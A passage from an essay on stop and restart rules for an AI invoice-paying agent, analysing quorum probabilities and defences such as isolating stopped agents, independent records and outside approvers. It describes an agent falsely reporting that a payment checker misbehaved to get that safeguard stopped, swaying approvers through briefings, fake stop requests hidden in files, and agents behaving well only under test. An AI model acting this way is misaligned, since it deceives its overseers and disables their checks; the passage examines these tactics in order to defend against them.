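| Any two of three approvers can restart it, and they do so wrongly | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| All three must approve, and they do so wrongly | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

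Both halves of the asymmetry still outperform the looser or stricter alternatives when the agent influences its operators. If it influences each person separately, a single-person stop catches 41% more of all dangers than a two-person rule, up from 26% more without influence. But protection is much weaker overall. Under the asymmetric rule, this influence raises the chance that a danger goes unnoticed or survives a restart vote from about 8.5% to 41%.

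The agent's influence affects the restart more than the stop because operators and approvers get their information differently. To prevent a stop, the agent has to sway every operator who would otherwise act. Even if it completely convinces four operators, the fifth still has a 0.4 chance of stopping it. Operators also learn about trouble from different sources. A clerk may take a supplier's angry phone call, while the treasurer sees the bank balance. The three approvers tend to review the same incident file together, so a persuasive briefing in it reaches them all at once. If the operators all rely on one dashboard, the company loses the advantage of separate sources.

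The agent also benefits from asking repeatedly. If it sways three approvers independently and they judge each request afresh, the chance that at least one of five requests succeeds is 0.49, compared with 0.04 without the agent's influence.

### Getting a rival or a safeguard stopped

An agent could also exploit the single-person stop by persuading an operator to halt a different system. Suppose the wholesaler has a second AI agent that checks each payment against the supplier's old bank details. The invoice agent falsely reports that this checker has frozen forty valid payments. If each of the five operators has a 0.1 chance of acting on the report, there is a 0.41 chance that at least one stops the checker. The quorum then harms the company, because the checker stays off until three people approve its return, while the invoice agent keeps making payments.

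The wholesaler can remove the benefit of this trick by making the invoice agent pause whenever the checker stops. It could also let one person restart the checker, because the checker can block payments but can't make them. Rules that make an agent easier to stop than to restart assume that the agent is safer off, but it is usually safer to keep a safeguard running.

A fake request can stop some agents without fooling a person. In another part of their study, Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and database results that the models read while working, and gave the models no signature to check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Claude Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. But Qwen ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on the same kind of task when it could not check them. A stop control outside the agent avoids this trade-off because text hidden in the agent's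 files can't activate it.

An agent might also try to get itself stopped. Thornley's first theorem predicts this for an agent that prefers to be off. More speculatively, an agent might cause repeated false alarms to wear the approvers down until they sign without looking.

### Defences against influence

The most direct defence is to cut off contact. A stopped agent should have no way to message the approvers, and nobody should ask a running copy to argue for the restart. The political persuasion experiments support this, because a conversation changed opinions more than a written message from the same model. But the written message also had an effect, so approvers should not rely on reports the agent wrote before it was stopped.

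The ban needs technical enforcement. Perez reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. At the wholesaler, the agent could get a message to the approvers through another agent or a note left in shared storage. If the security engineer needs to question a copy, they can do so alone and pass on only what other records confirm.

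If an agent can influence its operators, the approvers need evidence that it can't alter, such as the bank's own list of payments. Citigroup's $81 trillion error supports the use of separate records, although nobody there was trying to mislead the checkers. Independent records protect better against false claims than against a misleading selection of true ones, so the approvers should choose which records to examine themselves instead of following the agent's references.

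Private votes before discussion stop one swayed approver from convincing the others. A student experiment on bribery modestly supports this practice, but it involved no AI. Private votes don't reduce the influence of a briefing that all three approvers have already read, so the 0.38 in the table would not change.

Limiting each incident to two requests would lower the chance of a wrongful restart from 49% to 23% in the example. It would also give approvers fewer chances to pass a sound restart. With the original error rates, three approvers pass a sound restart 73% of the time on one request and 93% within two, so two seems a reasonable limit.

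These figures assume that approvers judge each request afresh. But approvers who have refused once may become more determined to refuse, or they may tire and approve. Theory offers little guidance, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a single exchange between a robot and a person and leaves repeated exchanges for later work. The limit should cover all requests about the same incident, whoever makes them. Otherwise, the agent's owner could have a colleague ask again.

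On these figures, the best defence against a shared briefing is an approver whom the agent can't reach. If one of the three approvers sees nothing that the agent produced and keeps the original error rate of 0.2, the chance of a wrongful restart falls from 0.38 to 0.08. Even if this approver knows less about the agent and has an error rate of 0.3, the chance is only 0.12. This works only if the restart requires that approver's vote. If any two approvers are enough, the other two can restart the agent on their own, and the chance remains 0.44.

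This argument relies on assumed error rates, and the outsider still needs real evidence to examine. The wholesaler's outside accountant, who works from bank statements, suits the role better than a treasurer who reads the agent's summary every morning.

### Whether AI reviewers should count towards the quorum

An AI reviewer could read every log within minutes and would have no bonus at stake, but its reliability is hard to establish. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested an AI monitor, a model that reviews an agent's actions and flags harmful ones. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A company that saw only the lowest figure would trust the monitor far too much.

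A reviewer may also make the same errors as the agent. Two models from the same family share much of their training, so an email that deceives one may deceive the other. Models from different companies may share less, but they probably learned from much of the same public text. Under what the nuclear handbook calls high dependence, even a reviewer that rarely errs alone would repeat the agent's mistake about half the time. The wholesaler could test whether that level fits two related models by giving both the same planted frauds and counting how often they miss the same ones.

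The logs could influence the reviewer, because they contain text from the fraudster and the agent. The planted requests that stopped Gemini show that text in a file can change whether a model continues its work. A sentence in an old email might similarly persuade a reviewer to approve a restart.

For these reasons, an AI reviewer's approval should not replace any of the three human approvals. Its objections can still be useful. If an objection makes the human approvers look again and an approval changes nothing, a deceived reviewer does little harm, as long as the approvers don't become less careful because the AI is also checking. They should be able to overrule an objection in writing, since the agent or a fraudster could also trick the reviewer into raising a false one.

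### Good behaviour in tests as grounds for a restart

In the earlier example of testing a copy of the agent, a failed repair would let through one fraudulent email in ten. If the approvers initially think there is a 50% chance that the repair failed, thirty passed tests reduce that chance to about 4%.

That calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If there is a 30% chance that an agent with a failed repair would recognise the tests and behave well only during them, thirty passes leave a 25% chance that the repair failed. More tests of the same kind could never lower that chance below 23%. The concern has some basis. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes behave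 differently when monitored.

More realistic tests may be harder to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for standard programming tasks, but 0.79 for tests built from developers' real conversations. Transcripts of genuine use scored 0.81, so the realistic tests were rated no more likely to be evaluations than ordinary work was. However, the models under test might respond to different clues. The wholesaler could build a similar test by replaying last month's invoices with a few bank details changed.

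Limits on what the agent can do are better grounds for a restart, because they don't depend on its good behaviour. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It relied on limits of this kind to restart. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most testing after it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the tests' design.

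The wholesaler's equivalents are having a person confirm every change of bank details and holding each payment until the evening. The approvers can test both measures by trying to send a payment that bypasses them. Even if the agent suspects a test, that doesn't affect whether the bank holds the money.
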